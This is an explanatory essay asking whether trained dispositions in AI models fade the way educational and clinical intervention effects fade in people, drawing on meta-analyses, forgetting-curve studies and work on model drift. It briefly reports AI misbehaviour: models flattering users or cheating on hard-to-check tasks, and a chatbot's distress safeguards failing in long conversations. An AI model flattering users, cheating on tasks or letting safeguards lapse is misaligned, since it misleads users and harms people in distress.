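# Do trained dispositions fade in AI models as the effects of interventions fade in people?

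## What does it mean for an effect to fade, and what is frozen in a deployed model?

Schools, clinics and charities run programmes meant to change people lastingly, for example by making children better at arithmetic, calmer in class or less likely to drink as teenagers. Such programmes often work at first and then lose much of their effect, usually within a year or two, which researchers call fade-out. The companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also try to instil lasting dispositions, which are tendencies to behave in a certain way across many situations. For example, they train a model to tell the truth or to turn down requests for help with a weapon. Whether these dispositions fade the way programme effects do depends on what shrinks when an effect fades, and on what can still change in a model once the public is using it.

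### Effects as differences

A pupil who improves after taking an extra mathematics course might have improved just as much without it, since children get better at mathematics anyway. Researchers therefore define an intervention effect as the difference between how people do after the intervention and how the same people would have done without it. Nobody can observe that second outcome, called the counterfactual, so researchers use the outcomes of an untreated comparison group in its place, as Bailey, Duncan and colleagues explain in *Persistence and Fade-Out of Educational-Intervention Effects* (2020). If people are assigned to the programme at random, the groups start out alike on average, and a later gap between them is a fair estimate of the effect. Untreated children may still get other help from their school, for example when they miss out on a tutoring scheme, and the estimated effect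 of the scheme is then smaller.

Tests differ in their scoring, so researchers usually express the gap in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread around their average:

effect = (average of the treated − average of the untreated) ÷ SD of the untreated

Fade-out means that an intervention's effect shrinks after the intervention ends. The persistence rate is the share of the end-of-treatment effect that remains at a later follow-up. On a test with bell-shaped scores, an effect of 0.30 standard deviations (SD) puts the average treated pupil ahead of about 62% of untreated pupils. *How General is Educational Intervention Fadeout* (Watts, Hart and Bailey, 2025) gives the example of a made-up mathematics programme whose effect is 0.30 SD when it ends and 0.10 SD a year later. The persistence rate is 0.10 ÷ 0.30, or 33%, so 67% of the effect has faded.

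Both figures have to concern the same outcome. If a programme teaches children to sound out words but their grasp of whole passages never improves, the gain has failed to transfer to another skill, which Watts and colleagues treat as a separate problem from fading. Some researchers use "fade-out" only for effects that vanish altogether, but Bailey and colleagues use it for any decline, so an effect can fade and still partly persist. This broader sense is more useful for a comparison with models because it lets us ask how much of an effect remains.

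A fall from 0.30 to 0.10 SD could have different causes. The treated pupils may have forgotten much of what they had learned and slipped by 0.20 SD over a year while the untreated pupils made no progress. Or both groups may have learned a lot, with the treated gaining 0.80 SD and the untreated 1.00 SD, so the gap narrowed by 0.20 SD although no treated child lost anything. (Both sets of numbers are invented and hold the SD constant.) Researchers call the second pattern catch-up. The two patterns call for different remedies, because revision might help a child who forgets but doesn't stop classmates from learning the same material a year later.

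An effect can also appear to fade because of how it is measured. On some tests, scores spread out as children grow older, so a constant gap in raw points becomes a smaller number of standard deviations. Bailey and colleagues consider this and other measurement explanations at length and doubt that they fully account for fade-out.

### Weights, context and the stages of training

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. Software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the function again. The function contains many adjustable numbers, often billions, called weights. Training sets the weights, which then determine the probability of each possible response to any input. The response itself can vary because the software may pick at random among likely tokens.

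Developers set a model's weights in stages. In pretraining, they train the model on enormous amounts of varied text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of AI capabilities and risks, calls the result a "base model", which has broad information but is not specialized for any particular task. Many developers then add a stage called midtraining, which uses selected documents. The boundary between the two stages is loose. For example, the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), on a recent language model, classes everything as pretraining but describes a clear narrowing. The model trained on 10 trillion tokens of broad text, then on 1 trillion tokens from the same collection under a much stricter quality filter, and then on 0.9 trillion tokens that teach it to handle longer inputs and add examples of reasoning and of work as an agent.

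Post-training follows, in which developers work on behaviour directly. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they train the model further on example responses, such as a polite refusal or an honest "I don't know". In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own responses, a person or a program scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers typically alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specification. Most attempts to give a model good character happen during post-training, though developers can start earlier.

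The developer then stops training the model. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) sums up the usual life of a model as "Train → Freeze → Evaluate → Deploy". A frozen model's weights do not change while it is in use, even over millions of conversations. Developers collect feedback and train new versions separately, then release the result as a discrete update. Users may not be told about an update, so a chatbot whose manner seems to have changed over a summer may be running on different weights under the same name.

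During use, the model has a context, which is the text it receives at that moment, including the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, any documents and any notes from earlier sessions. The context window limits how much text the model can take in at once, and its contents are lost when the session ends unless other software saves them. Products with a "memory" feature store notes about the user and put them back into the context next time, without changing the weights.

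A model's behaviour can therefore change at three points.

Further training changes the weights, which can change the model's response to any input. It could therefore alter any disposition the model acquired at an earlier stage.

A model's response depends on both its weights and its context, so a change of context can alter behaviour a great deal without changing the weights. Post-training teaches a model to play a helpful character that developers often call the Assistant. Anthropic's *Assistant Axis* raises the possibility that in some situations another character replaces this one, without any change in the weights.

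Finally, a model's average behaviour can change because of distribution shift, a change in the kinds of input it receives compared with training or earlier use, even if its response to each particular input stays the same. Suppose a developer trains a model to admit uncertainty. On short factual questions, the trained copy does so in 80% of the cases where it should, and an untrained copy in 50%. On long programming tasks, both do so in 40%. When short questions make up 90% of use and long tasks the rest, training raises the average rate by 27 percentage points (0.9 × 30). If use shifts to half short questions and half long tasks, the gain falls to 15 points, a persistence rate of 56%, even though the weights have not changed.

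Whether this counts as fade-out depends on the outcome measured. The effect has shrunk across all use but hasn't changed on a fixed list of questions. Research on people has a related difficulty. Pupils who do well only on the items their teachers drilled may never have acquired the underlying skill, and Bailey and colleagues think such cases are better described as having no initial effect than as having one that faded. Similarly, a model that tells the truth only on questions resembling its training examples never acquired the general disposition, and testing it on other questions would have revealed its lapses on the first day.

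Models are easier to study than people in one respect. A developer can keep a copy of the weights from before a treatment and run the treated and untreated models on identical inputs, which comes close to observing what the treated model would have done without the treatment. To learn how later training affects a disposition, researchers can give both models the same further training and compare them again, a design referred to below as a branch comparison.

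### The argument from frozen weights

These definitions suggest a quick reason for thinking that the human record has nothing to offer:

1. Intervention effects on people fade because people keep learning after the intervention ends.
2. A frozen model does not learn from its use.
3. So the rates at which effects fade in people do not predict how long a trained disposition lasts in a frozen model.

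Nobody seems to have published the argument in exactly this form, but its parts are easy to find. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative states the second premise without qualification. The law professor Wilf-Townsend (2025) states it for most models then on the market in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*. Both write about testing and regulation, and neither discusses fade-out in people. A commenter on Herd's essay on memory, discussed below, argues more bluntly that weights are frozen after training and that what a model picks up from context is too weak to matter.

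The first premise is too simple. Learning explains both catch-up and interference, the loss of earlier learning through later learning. But Bailey and colleagues also point to plain forgetting, including of material that people would never otherwise have met, where no comparison group could be catching up. Forgetting may be partly a matter of new memories interfering with old ones, but the argument should not depend on that. It can be repaired, since a file of weights does not decay either. If the file is loaded after ten years and given the same input, it yields the same probabilities. The second premise should then say that a frozen model changes neither through use nor through the passage of time, which is if anything a safer claim.

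Some researchers hold that effects fade when children move on to schools that do not support what the programme taught. Such a child may still have the skill but no occasion to use it, so the effect could fade without any learning or forgetting. A frozen model also meets new surroundings, in the form of context and shifting inputs. At least one proposed cause of human fade-out therefore does not obviously depend on anything that freezing removes, and I think this is the argument's main weakness.

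Herd (2025) disputes the second premise in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system about as capable as people across most tasks.) He argues that models will acquire memory that lasts beyond a single session because it is useful for work, and that what they store will alter how they act on their values. In his example, an agent concludes that "people" includes some animals or some AI systems, and saves that conclusion. Its trained commitment to being helpful and honest towards people then extends to those beings, and if the conclusion is stored in a notes file, this happens without any change to the model's weights.

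Herd was describing a possibility. In April 2025 he knew of no agent with the kind of self-directed long-term memory he had in mind, and he called for experiments because the existing signs were anecdotal. His case also leaves the second premise literally true if "model" means the weights, since deleting the notes restores the old behaviour. But he shows that the system people actually deal with, weights plus memory, could drift while the weights stay fixed, and that may be what matters to a user. Memory that works by retraining would make the premise false. In December 2025 Wilf-Townsend wrote that no AI lab had yet released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use, though he noted a coding tool whose developer updates it several times a day. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports an unreplicated experiment in which a model edited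 its own weights.

Even if both premises are granted, they show only that the rates at which effects fade in people don't predict anything about a frozen model. They don't show that a frozen model's dispositions last. That would require learning and decay to be the only ways an effect can shrink, and the uncertainty example above is already a counterexample. The conclusion also doesn't cover a model whose developer has resumed training. Such a model is learning again, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative observes that safety training sits in the same weights as everything else, with no barrier around it. The argument therefore has some force if a single set of weights corresponds to a person, but if a product that is repeatedly updated does, learning never really stops and the comparison with people becomes relevant again.

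Researchers who study interventions in people also disagree about whether to expect effects to last. Bailey and colleagues describe some who expect effects to fade by default, because the traits and surroundings that made people differ in the first place remain, and others who expect them to persist, because early skills correlate strongly with later ones. Writers on AI can borrow either expectation. *From Model Training to Model Raising* (2025) compares training a model to bringing up a child and proposes building values in from the start, so deeply that the model could not function without them. This proposal draws on the idea that early influences have the deepest effects. Watts and colleagues list "earlier is better" among the long-standing assumptions about interventions that still need testing.

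If trained dispositions faded at anything like the human pace, a developer who had made a model honest would have to keep retraining it, and a safety test passed at launch would soon stop describing the model accurately. Persistence would help that developer, but it would also preserve bad habits learned in training, such as flattering users or cheating when a task is hard to check. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative warns that nobody yet knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* extends the concern much further into the future. Death has always limited how long any set of values can stay in power, because new generations replace the old, but digital minds would face no such limit. Forethought also describes how people might reload an original AI system to check whether its successors,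 whose weights have since changed, still hold to its goals. The reloaded copy would contain whatever its trainers had put into it, including their mistakes.

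## How fast do effects on people fade, and why?

The broadest estimate of how fast effects fade in children comes from a meta-analysis by Watts and colleagues, which pooled 87 randomised trials of educational programmes. These included preschools, reading tuition, lessons on managing emotions and courses meant to keep teenagers off drugs. The programmes lasted about seven months on average, and the children ranged in age from newborn to 14. The meta-analysis included only outcomes that researchers had measured in the same way at the end of the programme and at a later follow-up, so a change of test could not explain a change in the effect.

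### How much remains after a year

The average effect was 0.30 SD when the programmes ended, 0.21 SD six to twelve months later and 0.07 SD after one to two years. After that it was about 0.10 SD, but few studies followed children for so long. The later averages come from fewer and different trials, since the studies that kept following children tended to be those with larger effects at the start. When Watts and colleagues adjusted for similarity between results from the same study, the first three averages were 0.26, 0.15 and 0.09 SD. With or without this adjustment, more than half of the average effect remained after six to twelve months, and most of it had gone after one to two years.

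Older reviews of narrower kinds of programme also found that effects fade. Bailey and colleagues cite one on phonological awareness (the ability to hear the separate sounds in words) in which effects had halved after about eight months. They also cite a review of 51 programmes to boost learning, in which the average effect was 0.45 SD when the programmes ended and 0.10 SD three to four months later. But the second figure covers only the studies with a follow-up, so some of the drop may come from averaging a different set of studies.

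Averages can't tell us whether large and small effects fade alike. Watts and colleagues therefore fitted a straight line that predicts the effect at six to twelve months from the effect on the same outcome at the end:

forecast = 0.06 + 0.46 × effect at the end

The slope of 0.46 means that if one programme's effect is 0.10 SD larger than another's when they end, its predicted effect at follow-up is about 0.05 SD larger. The constant of 0.06 is the predicted follow-up effect for a programme that had no effect when it ended. For a programme with an effect of 0.30 SD when it ended, the predicted follow-up effect is 0.06 + (0.46 × 0.30), or about 0.20 SD.

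| Effect at the end (SD) | Forecast at 6 to 12 months (SD) | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.13 | 86% |
| 0.30 | 0.20 | 66% |
| 0.60 | 0.34 | 56% |

Watts and colleagues use only the slope as the persistence rate and conclude that 46% of an effect lasts. (They give the corresponding fade-out as 56%, but 100% minus 46% is 54%.) If the persistence rate is the share of the whole effect that remains, as defined earlier, it must also include the constant, which makes it 66% for an effect of 0.30 SD. Including the constant matters most for small effects, where it makes up much of the forecast.

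The meaning of the constant is less clear. A reading programme might also make a child keener on school, which would raise later reading scores in a way the first test didn't measure. But random error in each trial's estimate of its effect at the end can also produce a constant, because it flattens the fitted line and raises the point where it starts. Watts and colleagues accept that error and the quirks of individual studies may account for part of the constant. If so, the true slope is somewhat steeper than 0.46.

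### Which programmes last

Researchers have suggested many features that might make an effect last, such as starting early, continuing for longer, involving parents or working on several skills at once. Watts and colleagues tested twelve such features. After accounting for the size of the initial effect, they found no type of programme that kept all of it. Two features appeared to make a difference, but neither result passes the stricter threshold for twelve tests, which will often produce a difference or two by chance. The slope was 0.49 for programmes with a narrow focus and 0.15 for broad ones, and 0.56 for children over seven and 0.33 for younger children. The age result runs against the belief that earlier is better, but it was reversed in the sparser data for one to two years.

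Persistence varies a good deal between studies. The slopes had a standard deviation of 0.24 around their average, so a study with a slope of 0.2 or 0.7 would not be unusual. Adding the twelve features to the model reduced this spread only to 0.18, and adding every other recorded feature raised it again to 0.22. Watts and colleagues also looked at the 199 effects that were larger than 0.20 SD at the end of the intervention. Only 37 of them (19%) had not shrunk a year later, and those 37 had no obvious feature in common. This count probably overstates the fading, because some of the selected estimates were large partly by chance, and such estimates tend to be smaller at the next measurement.

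The kind of skill taught also explains little about how fast gains fade. Some reading skills have an end point, such as knowing the letters of the alphabet, while others, such as vocabulary, can grow for life. *Using Meta-Analytic Data to Examine Fadeout and Persistence of Intervention Impacts* (Rosengarten, Hart and colleagues, 2024) found no evidence that gains in the first kind fade faster, though one might expect them to because every child soon learns the alphabet. In some versions of the analysis, gains in skills with an end point lasted slightly better. AI developers can learn little from these trials about how to make an effect last.

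### Does character last longer than skill?

Fading test scores may be the wrong comparison for trained dispositions, because a model's honesty or patience is more like a child's character than a child's arithmetic. Economists including James Heckman and Raj Chetty have suggested that programmes change lives mainly through social-emotional skills, such as self-control and getting on with others, rather than through the cognitive skills that tests measure. On this view, gains in character could last while test scores fade.

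The largest direct comparison does not support this. Hart, Bailey and colleagues, in *Fadeout and Persistence of Intervention Impacts on Social-Emotional and Cognitive Skills* (2024), analysed 86 trials with 56,662 participants and found that effects of the same initial size faded at similar rates for both kinds of skill over six to twelve months. At one to two years, persistence was lower, and effects on cognitive skills lasted slightly better if anything. *Timing Matters*, a paper on children's progress in reading, reports persistence rates from this analysis of 45% for the first period and 18% for the second, which are again slopes without the constant. The trials come from the same collection that Watts and colleagues used, so neither analysis independently confirms the other.

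Social-emotional gains may look durable because they start small. In the data of Watts and colleagues, programmes that targeted these skills had an average effect of 0.20 SD at the end and 0.18 SD at six to twelve months, so 90% remained. For all other programmes, the effect fell from 0.43 to 0.25 SD, so 58% remained. The line above, which uses only the size of the initial effect, predicts 76% and 60%. Initial size therefore accounts for about half of the gap between the two groups, and the rest is small enough to be noise.

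Some interventions have lasting effects, and the evidence for this comes mostly from clinics. Bailey and colleagues single out treatments for antisocial behaviour, cognitive behavioural therapy for adults, and a 2017 review by Roberts and colleagues of interventions, largely clinical ones, that changed aspects of adult personality. Many of these effects lasted for months or years, and some did not shrink at all between the end of treatment and the last follow-up. Training for the parents of children with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) has had similar results. *Sustained improvements by behavioural parent training for children with attention‐deficit/hyperactivity disorder* reports that only 10% of the effects that researchers had measured against a comparison group faded after the training ended.

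The evidence on social-emotional lessons in schools is more mixed. Bailey and colleagues count these lessons among the durable exceptions, citing a 2017 review by Taylor and colleagues. *Components Related to Long-Term Effects in the Intra- and Interpersonal Domains* describes the same review less favourably, because the follow-up effects, though positive, were generally smaller than the short-term ones. It also mentions a review of programmes to build resilience in which the benefits for anxiety and depression disappeared over time. Social-emotional gains can still last in individual trials. According to *How a Preschool Intervention Affected High School Outcomes*, they lasted to the end of elementary school in Head Start REDI, an enriched version of the American preschool programme Head Start, although gains in vocabulary and early reading faded after the children started school.

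The clinical results may differ because of who receives the treatment and what it changes. A therapist works on a specific problem with someone who has it, whereas a school programme often gives the same lessons to a whole class. Bailey and colleagues point out that clinical programmes often change a person's surroundings as well as teaching skills. In parent training, for example, the child goes on living with the trained parents after the course ends.

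Studies of therapy sometimes compare patients only with their own earlier scores, which cannot show whether untreated people have caught up. The ADHD review also compared patients with untreated people, and found that most effects lasted by either measure. Some treatments therefore produce lasting changes in behaviour, but the trials in children give no reason to assume that a change of character will outlast a gain in skill.

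### Is the fading real?

In *On the mechanisms of intervention effect fade-out*, Dietrichson, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tested measurement problems and other possible explanations for fade-out, using 677 effect sizes from 42 studies of school programmes for pupils at risk of falling behind. All the outcomes were standardised tests in mathematics or reading. The team checked whether the data showed the pattern each explanation predicts. *Explaining Fade-Out and Persistence of Intervention Effects*, a conference paper by Dietrichson with preliminary results, describes several of these checks and reports an average fade-out of about 50%, with a median follow-up of 12 months.

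Four of the explanations concern measurement. First, the group of children tested may change. If those who gained most move away before the follow-up, the average effect falls even though no child has lost what they gained. If this explains fade-out, studies that tested the same children both times should find none.

Second, scores may spread out with age. Suppose treated pupils lead by 6 points on a test with an SD of 20 points, an effect of 0.30 SD. If they still lead by 6 points a year later but the SD has grown to 24, the effect has fallen to 0.25 SD.

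The test scale could also make a gap between groups appear to shrink. Children of different ages take different tests, and test makers place the results on a common scale so that a seven-year-old's score can be compared with a six-year-old's. If a point on this scale does not represent the same amount of learning at every age, the measured gap can shrink even when the real one does not. If the scale is the cause, the gap should not shrink when children answer the same questions both times.

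The last possible explanation is regression to the mean. A measured effect always includes some luck, and programmes with lucky results are more likely to get a follow-up study, where results are usually less lucky. This would make effects smaller at the first follow-up, whenever it took place, but would not make them fade further over time.

Dietrichson and colleagues conclude that problems of measurement and estimation explain only a small part of fade-out. In an earlier version of the paper, *On the mechanisms of fadeout*, at least one test went against each of the first three explanations. Regression to the mean had less support in the data than the leading explanations, but no test clearly ruled it out. Some of the apparent fading probably comes from early results that were high by chance, but most of it reflects real changes in what the children can do.

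### Forgetting or slower learning?

Dietrichson and colleagues found evidence against forgetting, which would show up as treated pupils doing worse at follow-up on questions they could answer when the programme ended. The pattern with most support was that treated pupils kept improving, but more slowly than untreated ones, so their advantage shrank. The same happened in the Building Blocks trial of a preschool mathematics curriculum. These children apparently didn't forget much, so the fact that a frozen model cannot forget is a weaker contrast with people than it may seem.

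The tests did not rule out two explanations for the slower growth. One is that treated pupils cannot build on what they have learned. A child who learns fractions a year early gains a lead. But if the next year's lessons start from the beginning, or if fractions help little with the next topic, the child cannot extend that lead while classmates learn fractions too.

The other explanation is that parents and schools invest less in a child who seems to be doing well. A father might stop helping with homework, or a school might give the child's place in a reading group to someone else. The programme then replaces help that the child would otherwise have received later.

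The data could not separate these explanations, which have different implications for a programme's value. If a family cuts back on help, it has more time or money for other things, perhaps for a sibling, and the treated child's test scores do not include that benefit. If the child cannot build on the skill, there is no such benefit, and changing what the programme teaches or what the school teaches next might do more good. Dietrichson and colleagues also inferred both explanations from patterns across many effect sizes, without observing parents and teachers.

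The evidence against forgetting comes from mathematics and reading, which pupils practise at school almost every day, so it may not hold for material that nobody revisits. Bailey, Watts and Hart (2026), in an article for general readers, point out that effects also fade in studies of adults whose untreated peers would not be expected to catch up.

John Protzko's 2015 meta-analysis of 23 evaluations of attempts to raise children's IQ seems at first to support forgetting as the explanation for fading, even in children. As Bailey and colleagues report, the average effect was 0.37 SD at the end of the programmes and shrank by about 0.10 SD a year, a rate at which it would reach zero in just under four years. Among the programmes that could reasonably be expected to raise IQ, the effect was larger (0.52 SD) but shrank faster, by 0.13 SD a year. When Protzko looked at the two groups separately,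 he found that treated children's scores fell after the programmes ended, while untreated children's scores did not rise.

An IQ score compares a child with others of the same age. Test makers set the average at 100 for every age group, with a standard deviation (SD) of 15 points. If a treated five-year-old answers 24 questions correctly when the average for that age is 20 and the SD is 8, the child is half an SD above average and has an IQ of 107.5. If a year later the child answers 28 correctly, and so does the average six-year-old, the child's IQ is now 100, even though the child can answer four more questions than before.

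Whether a falling IQ means that a child has lost ability therefore depends on how much other children learn over the same period. In the example, other children learn a lot, so the fall reflects slower progress. At an age when average performance hardly changes from year to year, the same fall would mean that the child had got worse. Bailey and colleagues conclude that Protzko's figures don't show whether the treated children lost any skill overall.

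If a programme's benefits had spread to the untreated children, say through friends or teachers, their IQs should have gone up. They did not, and Bailey, Watts and Hart take this as a sign that spillover is not a major cause of fade-out. Because IQ is adjusted for age, a steady IQ also means that these children were developing at the normal rate. The treated children must then have been progressing more slowly than normal. This fits the main finding of Dietrichson and colleagues, so the two studies need not conflict.

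### Effects that appear in adulthood

Although effects on children's skills fade, some programmes seem to benefit the same people decades later. The best-known is the Perry Preschool Project, which ran in Ypsilanti, Michigan, from 1962 to 1967. Its effect on IQ had fallen to about zero by third grade, when children are eight or nine, but as adults the participants were more likely to have a job, earned more and committed fewer crimes than the comparison group. These outcomes differ from IQ, so they do not contradict the fade-out.

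The usual account of Perry overstates the contrast. Its effects on achievement tests, unlike those on IQ, remained noticeable throughout childhood and adolescence, according to Bailey, Watts and Hart. The adult results are also less certain than their fame suggests. *Childhood Interventions and Life Course Development* (Hart, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2008 critique by the economist Anderson, who pointed out that different analyses had used different outcomes and samples of 60 to 120 people. He found only weak evidence that the programme reduced crime among the boys, and little evidence of the same effect in other early childhood programmes.

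In a working paper that has not yet been peer reviewed, Hart and colleagues looked beyond Perry to 29 programmes with randomised evaluations that measured outcomes both at the end of the programme and in adulthood, on average about 14 years later. With each programme counted once, the average effect was 0.14 SD at the end, 0.07 SD after six to twelve months, 0.06 SD after one to two years and 0.04 SD in adulthood. With each measured outcome counted separately, the adult average was 0.11 SD. Bailey, Watts and Hart summarise the adult average as about 0.05 SD, roughly equivalent to three more people in every hundred going to college.

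On these figures, the typical effect shrinks within a year or two, and adult outcomes then show an effect of about the same modest size. The popular story about Perry suggests instead that effects vanish and then return. The adult effects may be overestimated, because less precise studies reported larger ones. That can be a sign that disappointing results went unpublished, though small programmes may also have offered more intensive help. One statistical correction for this pattern cut the averages by 40% to 90%, but Hart and colleagues consider it crude and likely to overcorrect.

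The size of a programme's effect when the programme ends is a poor predictor of its effect in adulthood. Programmes with effects 0.10 SD larger at the end had effects only about 0.01 SD larger in adulthood, and this relationship could not be distinguished from chance. It also depended heavily on the Perry programme, which had the largest effects at both points. When Hart and colleagues left Perry out, the slope dropped from 0.13 to 0.04.

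It is still uncertain how a lasting benefit could follow a fading one. Hart and colleagues favour a theory in which a programme has many small effects that spread between a child's skills, relationships and opportunities. Learning to read earlier might improve a child's vocabulary and relationship with a teacher, and both could help with other subjects later. Each effect shrinks, but together they leave the child slightly better off. A simulation of this theory roughly reproduced the averages they observed, but there were only 29 programmes, so other theories might fit just as well.

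A simpler possibility is that a short-lived gain gets a child into a better environment. Hart and colleagues give the example of KIPP, a network of American charter schools that tries to raise middle-school pupils' results so that they can enter a strong high school. That high school may then help them go on to college, even if their original lead in test scores has disappeared by then.

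## Can an effect fade while a model's weights stay fixed?

People forget much of what they never revisit. The classic evidence comes from the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus, who in 1879 and 1880 memorized lists of nonsense syllables and relearned them after a delay.

### Forgetting and growing up

In *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus’ Forgetting Curve* (2015), Murre and Dros repeated the experiment with one subject, Dros, who was 22 and spent about 70 hours on it. Each list had eight rows of 13 syllables, and he recited each row until he could reproduce it without a mistake. He relearned each list once, between 20 minutes and 31 days later.

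Ebbinghaus measured memory by savings, the share of the original effort that a learner is spared when relearning something. Someone who needs 25 repetitions to learn a list and 20 to relearn it a day later has saved 5, or 20%. Savings are 100% if the learner still knows the list perfectly and zero if relearning it takes as many repetitions as learning it did.

| Time since learning | Savings, Ebbinghaus | Savings, Dros |
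|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 58% | 47% |
| 1 hour | 44% | 37% |
| 9 hours | 36% | 28% |
| 1 day | 34% | 32% |
| 2 days | 28% | 23% |
| 6 days | 25% | 17% |
| 31 days | 21% | 4% |

Ebbinghaus's savings fell 56 percentage points in the first hour and another 23 over the following month. Dros's 31-day figure is unusually low compared with the 20% and 26% savings of two subjects in an earlier German replication. Dros learned all his 31-day lists near the start, when he was learning faster, and correcting for this raises his figure to 14%. Each curve comes from one person, so the shape is better established than any single number.

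Savings measure how much less practice a learner needs than someone who has never seen the list, so the whole decline comes from the learner's forgetting. Savings can also reveal memory that an ordinary test misses. People who can no longer recite a list still master it in fewer attempts than a beginner, which Bailey and colleagues treat as a case of a faded effect re-emerging.

Psychologists disagree about why the curve falls. Some think memories decay with time, and others think later experiences interfere with them. *A Computational Model of Working Memory Integrating Time-Based Decay and Interference* points out that people who believe in decay also accept interference, so the dispute is about whether decay exists at all. A recent review, *Visual memory*, argues against decay. It describes an experiment in which students who slept after learning stopped forgetting once they were asleep,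 while students who stayed awake kept forgetting. In another experiment, researchers taught cockroaches to avoid part of their enclosure. Those that then spent a day immobile in a paper cone forgot less than those that ran about.

Another possible explanation for the sleep experiment's result is that sleep strengthens memories directly. Murre and Dros found that the forgetting curve probably jumps slightly upwards at 24 hours, which some researchers attribute to sleep. They could not separate the effect of time from the effect of the number of other lists Dros had learned in between.

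A frozen model's training cannot fade through either decay or interference. Its weights do not decay, and using the model does not update them, as Hydari and Iqbal explain in *The Token Not Taken* (2026), so nothing new can interfere with earlier training.

People also change as they grow up, with or without a programme. Bailey and colleagues give the example of self-control, which most children in an untreated group would develop anyway. Growth is also uneven. On standardised tests in reading and mathematics, American children gain more than 1 SD in the kindergarten year and less than a third of that per year in middle school, though schooling accounts for part of that. Untreated five-year-olds in a comparison group therefore keep changing, while an untreated copy of a frozen model stays as it was at launch.

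### The effect as an average over inputs

If neither copy changes, it may seem that the difference between them can't change either. That is true for any one input, but an intervention effect is usually an average over many:

effect at time t = average, over the inputs met at time t, of (treated model's score − untreated model's score)

An input here means the model's whole context, and its score on an input means its average score over many tries. If the inputs fall into kinds, the formula becomes

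E(t) = p₁(t) × d₁ + p₂(t) × d₂ + …

where p₁(t) is the share of use at time t that consists of the first kind of input, and d₁ is the gap between the treated and untreated models on that kind. With both sets of weights fixed and the scoring unchanged, every d is a constant. Only the shares can move, so the effect can change only if the inputs do.

The formula also limits how far the effect can move. An average cannot fall below its smallest component, so if training helps by at least 10 points on every kind of input, changing the proportions of those inputs cannot push the effect below 10 points. If training helps equally on every kind, changing the proportions leaves the effect the same. This kind of fading can therefore happen only to a disposition that is stronger in some situations than in others.

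Scoring can also change while the weights stay fixed. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports how often ChatGPT responds badly to users in distress, and warns that later measurements may not be comparable because the company's definitions and methods are still developing. Pairs of clinicians who rated these responses agreed on whether one was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time, so a new panel could produce a different effect from identical transcripts. Facts can change as well, so a model that confidently names a country's president may be right one year and wrong the next, even though its answer and weights are the same.

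Machine-learning researchers have long known that fixed models get worse as the world changes. *Temporal Generalization* (2025) shows a model trained once, in January 2012, falling further behind one that its developers update every month. *Drift Happens* (2026) compares several kinds of neural network on data spanning long periods. The features that made a network most accurate on data from its training period were the first to degrade. Networks built on frozen, pretrained components were somewhat less accurate at first but declined more steadily.

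These falls in accuracy don't necessarily mean that an intervention's effect has shrunk. If new inputs lower the treated and untreated models' scores by the same amount, the effect is as large as before. Suppose a model's rate of honest answers drops from 80% to 70% after launch. To tell whether the honesty training has become less effective, the developer would also have to test a copy without that training on the new inputs.

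### Noise without a trend

A model with fixed weights can give different answers to the same prompt because the software chooses randomly among likely tokens. Some variation remains even when the software always chooses the most likely token. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that, under this setting, OpenAI's small model gpt-4o-mini gave different outputs to repeated prompts about a quarter of the time. These differences, which the paper calls drift, don't move in a consistent direction, so they cannot make an effect fade.

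In a small test, chance variation can make an effect look as if it has faded. Suppose a tester runs two models on 200 conversations each, and both behave as desired about half the time. Chance alone will typically shift the measured gap between them by about 5 points, and the change from one such measurement to the next by about 7, so an apparent fall of 8 points would be weak evidence of fading. With 5,000 conversations per model, the typical errors are 1 and 1.4 points.

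Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, looked directly for a trend by giving one dated version of GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours from August to October 2025. The 6,930 answers averaged 0.63 out of 1, with no significant drift up or down over the three months.

The scores did rise and fall with the time of day and the day of the week. These rhythms accounted for about 20% of the variation in the averages, with a swing of 0.14 from peak to trough. Tschisgale and Wulff suspect that providers save computing power at busy hours, for example by sending some requests to a compressed version of the model, though they could not observe this. If they are right, a named version of a hosted model does not always use the same weights. Their evidence comes from one model and one problem, but it gives testers a reason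 to run the treated and untreated copies at the same time. Otherwise, a test on a Tuesday afternoon followed by one on a Sunday night could show a decline caused only by the timing.

### When use shifts

In the earlier example of a model trained to admit uncertainty, the training had no effect on long tasks. Suppose instead that a developer trains a model to correct users' mistakes rather than agree with them, and that the training helps everywhere, but unevenly. In short chats, the model corrects mistakes 30 percentage points more often than it would have without this training. In long working sessions, the gap is only 10 points. Short chats make up 80% of use at launch, but only 40% a year later, because many users have moved to long sessions. These figures are all invented.

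| | Short chats (effect 30) | Long sessions (effect 10) | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 80% of use | 20% of use | 26 points |
| A year later | 40% of use | 60% of use | 18 points |

The average effect falls from (0.8 × 30) + (0.2 × 10) = 26 points to (0.4 × 30) + (0.6 × 10) = 18 points, a persistence rate of 69%, even though the model hasn't unlearned anything.

The training always had less effect in long sessions, so the fall reflects a limit on how far the trained behaviour generalises beyond the situations in which the model learned it. Forgetting would mean that the model had become worse at something it used to do.

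The uneven effect in the example also occurs in practice. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledges that ChatGPT's safeguards for people in distress worked more reliably in short exchanges than in long ones. The chatbot might correctly point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentioned suicidal intent, but give an answer that violated its safeguards after many messages. OpenAI wrote that parts of the safety training "may degrade" as a conversation grows. However, the weights do not change during a conversation, and the same model would respond properly again in a new chat.

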